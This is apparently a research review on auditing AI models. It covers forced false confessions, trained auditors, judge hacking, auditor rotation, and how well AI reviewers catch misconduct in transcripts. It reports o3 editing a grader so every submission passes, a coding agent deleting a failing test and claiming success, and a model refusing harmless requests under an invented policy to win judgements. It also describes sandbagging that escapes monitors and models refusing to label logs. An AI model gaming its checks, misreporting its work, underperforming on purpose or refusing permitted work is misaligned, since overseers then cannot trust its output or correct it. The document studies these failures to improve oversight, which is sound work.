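A model may confess to something it couldn't have done. The Intercept (2026) described how Paul Heaton, a criminology researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, got ChatGPT to accept that it had hacked his email. Heaton used the Reid technique, a confrontational method of police interrogation. He told ChatGPT that things would go better if it admitted the hack, but this didn't work. He then falsely claimed that a named OpenAI employee had told him about a flaw in the system, and ChatGPT eventually endorsed a confession that Heaton had drafted.

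This is one anecdote, and in its confession ChatGPT mostly accepted the findings of an investigation it had no way to check. But a Petri auditor has more power over its target than Heaton had over ChatGPT, because the auditor can forge the target's tool results as well as lie to it.

Some models falsely confess without any pressure. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B about four behaviours that nobody had trained into it. Depending on the behaviour, it falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. At the 20% rate, and if the answers were independent, an auditor that asked Llama ten such questions would get at least one false confession about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

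Small changes in wording also changed the answers. The unmodified Llama said it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective". Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a version that did have a hidden objective, which was to exploit biases in the models that score AI answers during training. That version gave false denials on eight questions and falsely claimed to have a secret plan to take over the world.

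### Why a harsher auditor isn't always better

When a target talks an auditor out of a finding, the auditor accepts the target's account in place of the evidence. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and invent a finding, for example by forcing the target to repeat the auditor's own account as a confession, then reporting it as evidence. Both failures can occur in one audit if the auditor comes to believe a confession that it scripted.

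Making a lenient auditor harsher can replace missed faults with false accusations. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets have a fault. A lenient auditor that catches 60% of the faulty targets and wrongly accuses 1% of the others makes 12 correct accusations and about 10 false ones. A harsh auditor that catches 90% but wrongly accuses 20% makes 18 correct accusations and 196 false ones. Staff would have to check almost ten times as many reports to find six more faults, and they might soon stop taking the reports seriously.

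A harsh auditor can also be easy to persuade. It can accuse the bookkeeper in its first message and still drop the charge as soon as the bookkeeper mentions month-end procedures.

### Comparisons and clean targets

Rosu and Wang next based the reward on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, which proved harder to exploit. Both auditors faced the same planted fault, so neither could win just by having an easier target or a more alarming scenario. If one auditor forced a confession, the judge compared it with an investigation that might have shown the fault in the target's actions.

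Comparisons alone didn't keep false alarms low, so the researchers also had to include clean targets, which had no planted behaviour. A simplified reward shows why. Suppose that an accusation earns one point if the target has a fault and costs one point if it doesn't. An auditor that thinks a fault has probability *q* can expect this many points from making an accusation:

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

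The auditor should therefore accuse the target only if *q* is above 50%. If every practice target has a fault, *q* is 100% before the auditor asks any questions, so it never learns to withhold an accusation. In the best version of the training, half of each batch trained the auditor to avoid false alarms.

Some auditors also trained against targets from several model families, and they used a wider range of strategies. This training might help with unfamiliar targets, since an auditor that practised on only one family may learn that family's habits instead of general signs of a fault. But the best-scoring auditor doesn't appear to have trained this way, so a wider range of strategies didn't guarantee better audits.

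### How good was the trained auditor?

After three passes through the training, the best auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1. The two models had about the same composite score. Anthropic now uses newer models than these two as auditors, so the results don't show that a trained Haiku would beat its current auditors.

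The false-alarm score is impressive only alongside the audit-quality score, because an auditor that never accused any target would raise no false alarms. If 99.6 means that the auditor wrongly accused 0.4% of clean targets, it would raise about 16 false alarms about a faultless model in an audit the size of Mythos 5.1's, few enough for people to check easily.

A realism score of 14.0 is still low. If it is a win rate like the one Kissane and colleagues used, the judge spotted the audit 86% of the time. The scenario may also contribute to the low score. When Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario about resisting shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even after they gave the auditor real system prompts and code, but rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%.

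The trained auditor's skill also carried over to the fine-tuned targets in *AuditBench*, although Rosu and Wang's summary gives no figures. This matters because a planted system prompt describes the target's fault, so an auditor could learn just to make targets reveal their prompts, which wouldn't expose a fault that came from training. The *AuditBench* targets have no such prompt to reveal, so the auditor probably learned something more general. But every target in the benchmark has a fault, so the results don't show whether the auditor would falsely accuse a fine-tuned model without one.

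### Treating replies as data

To find out what the auditors had learned, Rosu and Wang had a small model summarise the auditor's strategy in each of 81,000 evaluation transcripts, then sorted the summaries into 14 types. The best auditor had mostly learned to run controlled experiments. It changed the framing or the scenario and used the differences in the target's replies to work out how the target reasoned, without pushing for a confession.

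Suppose the bakery's bookkeeper says it left out the duplicate payment because it only reports duplicates at the end of the month. An auditor could rerun the week with a colleague making the second payment and everything else unchanged. If the bookkeeper reports the colleague's duplicates in nine runs out of ten but its own in only two, the month-end rule can't explain the omission.

This approach can also find faults that a target has no knowledge of. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models with trained-in behaviours and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Some may have learned only an automatic response, without any underlying belief. Questioning such a model can't produce an informed confession, but a controlled comparison can still reveal the response.

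### Would this auditor be harder to persuade?

An auditor that runs experiments may be harder to persuade because it can test an explanation instead of judging whether it sounds reasonable. If the rerun with the colleague showed that the bookkeeper leaves out everyone's duplicates equally often, the auditor would have new evidence for the month-end explanation.

Every rerun also exposes the auditor to the same excuse again, which could add to drift. Experiments wouldn't help if a shared blind spot kept the auditor from thinking of the right comparison.

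Rosu and Wang's summary reports no test of persuasion. The closest evidence is the transfer to *AuditBench*, whose targets had learned not to confess. An auditor that believed denials would probably do badly there, but a denial is easier to resist than a plausible explanation.

Researchers could test this by running Strange Loop Canon's 150-case experiment with Haiku 4.5 before and after training. They would need to add cases in which the target's explanation is valid. They could also check whether the training helps more than a reminder to stay independent.

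### Could an auditor learn to please its judge?

Training rewards whatever the judge scores highly, which may differ from good auditing. The clearest evidence for this comes from experiments that trained models on tasks other than auditing, with judges that read only the finished text.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems. The reward came from a judge that decided whether each solution was correct without seeing the right answer. With one judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. When the reward came from the answer key instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller model showed no clear gain.

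More accurate judges were generally harder to fool, but even the largest Qwen judge accepted a solution that ended with the incorrect sum 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. That judge was fooled less than Llama and OLMo judges of about the same size, although it belonged to the same family as the models in training. It was also the most accurate of the three at the start, so sharing a family may not have been the reason. The result does show that choosing a judge from another family isn't enough to prevent it from being fooled.

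Judges that compare two answers can also be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to win comparisons on general requests. It learned to add invented requirements to the user's request, meet them in its answer, and praise its own work. These tricks also fooled GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the small model scored 90.8% on a creative-writing benchmark, ahead of several much larger models.

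When Liu and colleagues scored answers one at a time instead, the model learned to refuse harmless requests under a policy it had made up. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against this trick didn't stop it from working.

An auditor could use similar tricks, such as redefining the scenario in its report so that its own questions look decisive, or describing careful controls that it never ran. Rosu and Wang knew which behaviour they had planted in each target, a safeguard that a general writing task lacks. A judge with the same knowledge can check whether the auditor found the right fault. But the judge still has to decide which investigation was more thorough, and an auditor could sway that decision by making its work look more impressive than it was.

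The rise in audit quality could therefore reflect a mix of better auditing and better presentation. Rosu and Wang don't name the judge in their summary. If it was a Claude model, a bias toward Claude's style probably wouldn't explain much of the trained auditor's lead over Opus 4.6, since both are Claude models. That bias could matter more in a comparison with an auditor from another company.

An auditor might also learn to care about the grader itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded a certain coding style while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. Later versions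 followed the grader more often than earlier ones. In two further tests, a late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Researchers could apply the same method to a trained auditor. They would teach one copy that its grader rewards alarming reports while its developer wants careful ones, and teach a second copy the reverse. If the first copy accused many more clean targets than the second, the auditor's low false-alarm rate would depend on what it believed its grader rewarded, and might not last outside training.

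## Do rotation and auditors from other families help?

Changing who chooses and checks auditors can make their reports more honest, but the best evidence for this comes from human auditors, not AI ones. In the main experiment with AI reviewers from other model families, one reviewer corrected many of the first model's mistakes, while others made the results much worse. These reviewers read finished text and never talked to a target model.

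### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which visited three times a year and reported its measurements to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Of 473 plants, they randomly picked 233 and made four changes:

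- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. The other plants reported paying about 24,000, which was usually too little to cover the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

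Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but 59% were over it on the repeat visits. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In response, the plants cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared those firms' reports from both groups of plants, so it didn't come only from hiring more honest auditors.

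The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. But rotation had achieved little under the old rules. Those rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but they let plants choose and pay the next auditor too, and the reports were still unreliable.

### Does rotation work for human auditors?

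Many countries require listed companies to change their financial auditors regularly. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit must change after five years, but the firm can stay. The European Union also requires a change of firm, normally after ten years at most.

Supporters of rotation argue that a new auditor notices things the previous auditor had stopped questioning, and that long relationships make auditors trust managers too much. Opponents reply that a new auditor may miss errors while still learning the business.

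Research hasn't settled whether mandatory auditor rotation improves audits. In *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, Florio (2024) counted 43 studies with positive results, 41 with negative, 33 with neutral and 11 with mixed. The count doesn't weigh study quality, and many of the studies didn't observe compulsory rotation at all. Of the 80 studies that looked only at changing the firm, 52 came from countries that had never required it. Changing only the partner may do less, since the new partner has to criticise a colleague's work. CFO Dive reports on two studies that found no material improvement in audits after a change of partner.

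### Which causes carry over to AI?

An AI auditor has no fees or career to protect, so the accuracy bonus used in Gujarat has no direct equivalent for AI, though rewarding accuracy during training is similar.

But a factory that chooses its own auditor could look for a lenient one, and a developer could try several auditor models and publish the audit with the lowest scores. The developer could even do this without intending to mislead anyone, by preferring the auditor whose findings seem most reasonable to its staff. Assigning auditors centrally would prevent this, whether the auditors are people or models.

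Familiarity also affects AI auditors, by causing them to drift. A human auditor may come to feel part of the client's team over several years, but an AI auditor's context can fill with the target's words in an hour. Clearing the context undoes this at once.

A new AI auditor can also catch up faster than a new human one, because it can read its predecessor's notes in seconds. This removes much of the disadvantage of rotation, but the new auditor may pick up its predecessor's opinions from the notes along with the knowledge.

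### Three ways to rotate an AI auditor

Rotation could mean replacing the auditor with a fresh copy of the same model, switching to a different model during the audit, or using a different model for each release. These would protect against different kinds of capture.

| Change | Persuasion | Drift | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy during the audit | Discards the old auditor's concessions, but the copy is just as easy to persuade | Clears the accumulated text, unless the copy has to read it all | No effect |
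| Different model during the audit | Helps if the new model is harder to persuade | Same as a fresh copy | Helps if the new model isn't related to the target |
| Different model at each release | Helps only if the new model is harder to persuade | No effect within an audit | Helps if the new model isn't related to the target |

The benefit of a fresh copy depends on what it receives. Suppose the bakery's auditor has accepted that the duplicate payment was a "timing difference", and a fresh copy takes over after 15 turns. If the old auditor writes a summary, the copy may start from that explanation and never ask about concealment. If the copy gets the full conversation, it also reads the bookkeeper's explanations, but it hasn't already accepted them. A safer handover would contain the ledger pages, the payments and the questions already asked, without either side's interpretation.

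Switching to another model could also change how the bakery's owner writes, which might make the target suspect a test. An evaluator could avoid this by letting the first auditor finish the conversation and having another model start a separate one.

Changing the auditor at each release makes models harder to compare over time. If misbehaviour scores fall, the new target may be better behaved or the new auditor may be more lenient. Running the new auditor on the previous target as well would help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic has changed auditors between releases, but only from one Claude model to another.

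The experiments by Slater, Sheshadri, Rosu, Wang and their colleagues assigned one auditor to each audit, so they don't show whether any of these rotations improves accuracy. The best indirect support for using a fresh copy comes from Kim and Khashabi's experiment, in which a new session prevented some harmful changes of judgment but also some useful ones.

### When a second model reviews the first

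*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model from another family can correct a biased judge. The first model answered a question whose prompt contained a hint towards a wrong answer. A second model then read the same prompt and hint, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and made the final decision without being told to look for bias.

The researchers tested four kinds of hint, each on 200 exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. The first was a claim that 87% of respondents had chosen a wrong option, the second that leading professors favoured it, and the third that it was the user's own opinion. The fourth was a paragraph of plausible but irrelevant information.

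In most pairs, the first model was Qwen2.5-72B and the reviewer came from another family. In the same-family pair, Qwen2.5-72B reviewed the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Reviewer | Majority | Professors | Irrelevant text | User's opinion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen 72B alone) | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 72B, reviewing Qwen 7B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 | 80.7 |
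| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 77.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 60.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the reviewer should come from a different family, but their results support only the narrower claim that some outside reviewers help against some kinds of hint. GPT-4o helped a great deal when the hint appealed to a professor, and GLM-5 did when the hint was the user's opinion. But the five outside reviewers averaged 71.9%, worse than having no reviewer, and four of the five did harm when the hint was a false majority.

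The same-family result isn't a fair comparison either, because that pair started from a weaker model, Qwen 7B, which averaged 69.5% alone. To isolate the effect of family, a Qwen model and an equally capable model from another family would have to review the same reasoning.

The outside reviewers did better on a second task, which was closer to judging. The models chose between two responses after the user had stated a preference for the worse one. Qwen 72B alone agreed with the human label 25.5% of the time, the same-family pair 40.5%, and pairs with an outside reviewer between 45.0% and 53.0%. GPT-4o still did better alone (58.5%) than after reading Qwen's reasoning.

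### Why did a strong model review so badly?

Kimi-K2.5 resisted the hints best of the nine models when working alone, averaging 88.6%, but it was the worst reviewer. Alone with the false-majority hint, Qwen was right on 83.0% of the questions and Kimi on 87.5%, so both must have been right on at least 70.5%. With Kimi as reviewer, the pair got only 40.0% right. Kimi must therefore have rejected many correct answers that it would have given itself, so persuasion by Qwen doesn't fully explain its poor reviewing.

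The instructions may partly explain the poor results. Under the published review prompt, reviewers choose the better of two responses by answering "A or B", which doesn't suit an exam question with more options. If the researchers used the same wording for the exam questions, it could have confused some reviewers. But that wouldn't easily explain why Kimi did so much worse with a false majority than with irrelevant text.

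Adding more families didn't solve the problem. With the false-majority hint, a chain of six models from six families scored 39.0% when Kimi went last, 61.5% when GLM-5 went last and 83.5% when Qwen 72B went last. These scores are close to what Kimi and GLM-5 each scored as single reviewers and what Qwen scored alone. If audits work the same way, a developer that rotates several models through an audit should worry most about which one writes the final verdict.

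Wang and colleagues also built a rule for choosing a reviewer according to the type of hint:

score = 0.2 × (difference from the first model) + 0.3 × (accuracy alone) + 0.5 × (accuracy as a reviewer)

They measured the last term on half the questions and tested the rule on the other half. The rule chose GLM-5 when the user gave an opinion and GPT-4o otherwise, and 88.4% of the answers were correct. Always using GPT-4o gave 82.4%, and using no reviewer gave 80.5%. Without the last term, the rule picked Kimi every time and accuracy fell to 66.0%. Choosing the most different and most resistant model was therefore a bad strategy, and an evaluator should test each pair of models on cases with known answers.

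The rule requires knowing which bias is present, and an auditor often won't know whether a target is appealing to authority or just citing a relevant expert. The rule also did no better than Kimi alone, which averaged 88.6% on the full set of questions. The researchers assumed that the first model had to be kept for reasons such as cost. A developer free to replace its judge might get the same accuracy from one well-chosen model.

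### Companies that checked each other's models

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's public models. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its own internal tests, and both temporarily eased some safeguards, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

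PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for harmful help. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) also lists o4-mini among the models that cooperated more often with misuse. No model appeared seriously misaligned.

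Anthropic's praise for o3 is some evidence that a company can report fairly on a competitor. But the exercise couldn't measure the effect of model family, because the two companies used different tests. All six models are now old, and Anthropic's later audits still used Claude auditors.

Anthropic ran a smaller check for *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded how evenly six models treated requests from opposing political sides, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then graded some of the same material.

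Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time in a similar test. Chance alone would produce high agreement, because most responses were even-handed. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²).

The models' overall scores show a clearer difference between related and unrelated graders.

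| Measure | Correlation between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Correlation between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Acknowledging opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

On even-handedness, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4, a Meta model unrelated to either of them, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic checked by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request, while Claude failed them. Comparing the two graders exposed an ambiguity in the instructions that two Claude graders might not have revealed, because they agree almost perfectly. Some of the difference may also come from the grading method, since Claude's grades were based on word probabilities and GPT-5's on written answers.

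### Grading an audit's independence

A developer can call an audit independent because an outside firm ran it, even if the firm used the developer's own model. To prevent this, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on each of three axes.

The first, principal independence, depends on who controls and pays the auditor. The second, substrate independence, depends on how many components the auditor shares with the target, including the model family, tools and safeguards. The third, evidence independence, depends on who could have altered the records without anyone noticing. Each gets a grade, and the audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a company won't reveal which model it used, the audit's grade for substrate independence can't exceed 1.

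To show why all three matter, Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an AI agent that checks a company's purchases.

| Fault | What could expose it | Relevant axis |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent ignore a problem | An auditor that the same instructions don't fool | Substrate |
| A duplicate invoice names a different payee | A fixed program that compares the invoices | Substrate |
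| Someone rewrites the log afterwards | Records that reveal tampering | Evidence |
| The agent and its auditor secretly coordinate | An auditor with no shared vendor or tools | Substrate and principal |

In the bakery example, a fixed program could flag two payments for the same invoice every time, however reasonable the bookkeeper sounded, but it couldn't determine whether the bookkeeper had meant to conceal one.

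The paper also estimates what share of faults different audits would catch. In its model, an internal team using an agent from the target's family and ordinary logs would catch 5.9% of the faults in the first two rows and none in the last two. An outside firm with a related model and tamper-evident records would catch 8.9% of the paper's hardest class of fault. An internal team with unrelated models, a fixed checking program and stronger records would catch 51.6%.

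These figures come from assumptions, not measurements. The 5.9% figure rests on the assumptions that 90% of a related auditor's misses share a cause with the target's and that an internal team reports 60% of what its auditor finds. Reasonable changes to those two inputs give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model leaves out false alarms and anything the human team finds for itself. It supports checking all three axes, but it can't be used to work out how much a developer should spend on each.

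The grades also don't cover persuasion or drift. An auditor appointed by a regulator, built from an unrelated model and supplied with tamper-proof records could get the top grade and still accept the bookkeeper's excuse. The grades don't measure whether the auditor asked enough questions either, because an audit that stopped too early can have an authentic log. Ghanem and Al-Bander partly address this by asking that each record include a statement of what it covers and what it leaves out.

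### What outside auditors cost

The best unrelated auditor may be weaker than the developer's own model. Suppose a target has 100 faults, and auditors from its own family always miss 10 of them. A strong auditor from that family finds 80% of the other 90, or 72 faults. A weaker unrelated auditor finds 65% of those 90 and half of the 10, or about 64 in all. Replacing the strong auditor with the weaker one would mean finding about eight fewer faults. Using both would find about 89 if they miss faults among the 90 independently, compared with about 86 from two independent runs of the strong auditor. Adding the unrelated auditor is therefore better here than running the strong one twice, but this advantage would disappear if the faults missed by the whole family were rare.

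Refusals are another problem, as GPT-5.6's blocked audits showed. The 2025 exercise showed that companies can relax safeguards for one another, but it covered only public models, so it didn't settle how a rival's system could test an unreleased model confidentially.

A company might exaggerate a rival's faults, or two companies that audit each other might both be lenient in the hope of a lenient report in return. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to reduce both risks. An outside body could assign auditor models at random from an approved pool, pay for the audits centrally and rerun 20% of them with a different auditor. An audit the size of Mythos 5.1's would need about 820 extra sessions per model. The body could choose future auditors by how accurately they judge targets with and without planted faults.

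Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because another engineer could measure the same smoke, but a second AI auditor may share the first one's mistakes even if a different company built it. In the *Chain-of-Models* experiment, Qwen 72B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 all did badly when the user stated a wrong opinion, with between 59.5% and 65.5% of answers correct. Replacing one of these models with another would not have removed the weakness.

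## What do transcript review and rules for changing a verdict add?

A second reader can correct an auditor's misleading report if it reads the original transcript, but it can't find out how the target would have answered a question the auditor never asked. Rules for changing a verdict can make an unjustified change easier to spot, although the essay that proposed the strictest rule didn't test it. The main experiment on transcript review used AI models that read finished records and never talked to a target.

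### What a second reader can repair

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to update a set of software tests. It failed to convert one test, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the tests. The deletion appears in the agent's written reasoning, so a reader can catch the false report from the whole transcript but not from the closing summary alone.

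The same applies to an auditor's report. The bakery's auditor might write that the bookkeeper "left a minor item out of a summary". A second reader that reads the bookkeeper's claim that all invoices were settled can restore the more serious finding. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, this is roughly how a person caught the two saboteurs that the automated report left out.

A careful reader can also notice that the auditor didn't ask an important question and can request another run, but a reader with the same blind spot may miss it too.

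Some faults leave no trace in the transcript. The UK's AISI tried to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests (sandbagging). Automated tools and people reading random transcripts both failed, because the team that built the models had trained them to imitate weaker ones very closely. Methods that examined the models' internal workings were more promising.

### How well do AI models review transcripts?

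Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, gave several models MALT, a collection of agent transcripts that people had already labelled. It contains runs in which agents misbehaved and harmless runs for comparison. METR (2025) had built MALT because it was starting to use AI monitors and had no reliable answers to check them against.

The reviewers were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Hall and Thompson allowed the reviewers to wrongly flag 5% of the harmless transcripts, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

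In one case that every reviewer caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve a programming-contest problem. It found that it shared a code library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It also wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would treat every submission as correct. OpenAI's own models were among the reviewers that called this reward hacking, so having the same developer as o3 didn't stop them from flagging it when the evidence was this plain.

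The reviewers missed some subtler cases of reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the test, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking and gives a range of 71–81% for sandbagging. All the sandbagging was artificial. Researchers usually produce such transcripts by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing that instruction out of its reasoning. AISI's failure with models trained to sandbag suggests that more careful sabotage would be harder to catch.

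The MALT test also measured whether a reviewer noticed misconduct, not whether it described the misconduct fairly. A reviewer could do well on it and still write a misleadingly mild account of the behaviour it found, as an AI analyst did in METR's Hugging Face investigation.

Newer transcripts may be harder to review than MALT's, which date from 2025 or earlier. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026), AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the models it tests before release.

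Hall and Thompson also tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept close to METR's original wording so the results would be comparable. Anthropic's own judge, Mythos 5, scored thousands of transcripts, so Claude models don't refuse this kind of work in every set-up. An evaluator should still test for refusals before relying on a model to review an audit. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a company's model can faithfully review another of the company's models.

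### Why most alerts can be false

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how rare misconduct is. Zhang studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe attempts to evade monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in around 2% of sessions. The table shows what a reviewer would flag among 10,000 transcripts if it caught 80% of the misconduct and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts.

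| Transcripts with misconduct | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| 200 (2%) | 160 | 490 | 75% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | about 500 | 98% |

If 2% of transcripts contained misconduct, someone would have to read 650 flagged transcripts to find 160 real cases, and would still miss another 40. OpenTools reports that Hall and Thompson's figures amount to 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio would arise if 3–4% of transcripts contained misconduct.

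A second model can check the alerts before a person sees them. Zhang's team had GPT-5.6 Sol sceptically check the cases flagged as severe. If a second reviewer were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, the 650 alerts would shrink to about 128 real cases and 25 false ones. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.4, close to the average that Kohli measured among judges, about 141 real cases and 211 false ones would remain. A second model that tends to make the same errors as the first would therefore leave a person about 352 alerts to read instead of 153.

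Hall and Thompson conclude that these reviewers aren't good enough where almost every case must be caught, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate doesn't require knowing which alerts are real, because a researcher can correct for the reviewer's known error rates:

share with misconduct = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If the reviewer in the table flagged 6.5% of transcripts, the estimate would be (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 2%. When misconduct is rare, though, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the true rate on these transcripts were 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 0.7%. A reviewer that was lenient towards related models would have a lower catch rate for them, so the researcher would have to measure its errors separately for each model family.

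### A rule for changing a verdict

Reviewers read the transcript after the audit, but a rule can constrain the auditor during it. Strange Loop Canon proposes a rule for when the auditor has objected that a required point lacks support. The auditor may then change its verdict to compliant only if the target supplies admissible evidence for that point, or if the auditor explicitly withdraws the requirement and says why.

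In the bakery case, the auditor might record the objection "Nothing shows that the bookkeeper took any step to correct the duplicate payment." Suppose the auditor can also read the bakery's emails and the owner's standing instructions. The rule would treat four possible replies from the bookkeeper differently.

| The bookkeeper's reply | What the auditor finds | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
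| Bookkeepers normally clear up duplicates at the end of the month | No new fact about this payment | The objection stands |
| It emailed the supplier on Tuesday to ask for a refund | The email is in the sent folder | The evidence meets the objection |
| The owner leaves all refunds to an outside accountant | The standing instructions confirm this | The auditor may withdraw the requirement if it explains why |
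| The two payments have different invoice numbers | The numbers were in the ledger all along | Unclear |

The last reply is a difficult case because it may answer the objection without adding a fact to the record. It would be reasonable to accept an overlooked fact if the auditor can cite the ledger line and a fresh reader agrees that it answers the objection.

Strange Loop Canon's main reservation is that the rule is extremely stringent, because it would require people to foresee everything that might happen. That would remove many of the benefits of using a language model as the auditor. An audit for unknown faults is useful because it can notice behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit, so its requirements can't all be listed in advance as they can in a company's purchasing policy.

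The auditor could avoid some of this by writing its own requirement when it first objects. Then nobody has to prepare a complete list, but the auditor has to be specific. An email could settle whether the bookkeeper had asked for a refund, but no evidence could settle an objection like "the bookkeeper seems evasive".

The rule also has two loopholes. An auditor that has come to share the target's outlook can withdraw the requirement and give the target's own reason for doing so, though this leaves a written record that a second reader can check without rereading every audit. And because the rule restricts only changes to "compliant", an auditor could still reduce a serious deception to a minor lapse. Audits that score severity would need the rule to cover any reduction in the score.

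Strange Loop Canon didn't test this rule. A test would need valid replies as well as empty ones, because an auditor could follow the rule perfectly by never changing its verdict.

### Four related measures

An evaluator can have the auditor record a verdict before the target replies. The 150-case experiment did this in every case, which let Strange Loop Canon count the reversals. But without cases where no verdict was recorded, the experiment can't show whether recording one makes an auditor harder to persuade. Recording a verdict might also make the auditor keep a wrong first judgment.

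The same experiment offers some indirect support for hiding the auditor's reasoning from the target, since the most stubborn failures occurred especially when the target could read that reasoning and the auditor had the raw evidence. The essay doesn't separate the effects of those two conditions. However, if the reasoning is hidden, an honest target can't clear up a misunderstanding it doesn't know about. The auditor could instead ask a narrow factual question, such as whether the bookkeeper had contacted the supplier, without revealing why the answer matters.

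Another measure is to make the auditor quote a passage from the transcript to support each claim. Rosu and Wang found that some auditors learned to state conclusions they hadn't established, and a missing quotation would expose many such claims. A simple program can check that a quotation appears in the transcript, but not whether it supports the claim. For example, an auditor can quote the bookkeeper's month-end explanation accurately and still wrongly accept it as an excuse. Petri's judge already cites numbered messages, but the evidence so far doesn't show whether citations reduce capture.

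Researchers have come closest to testing the last measure, hiding the target's identity from the judge. The effect in Anthropic's label test was small, so removing the name would probably help little, but it is easy enough to do anyway.

### What people add

People can bring judgment that an AI auditor lacks, but they may stop using that judgment when the AI offers them a finished answer. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without AI help. One AI agent suggested scenarios, another flagged possible failures in the assistant's replies, and a third drafted the report. People made the final decisions.

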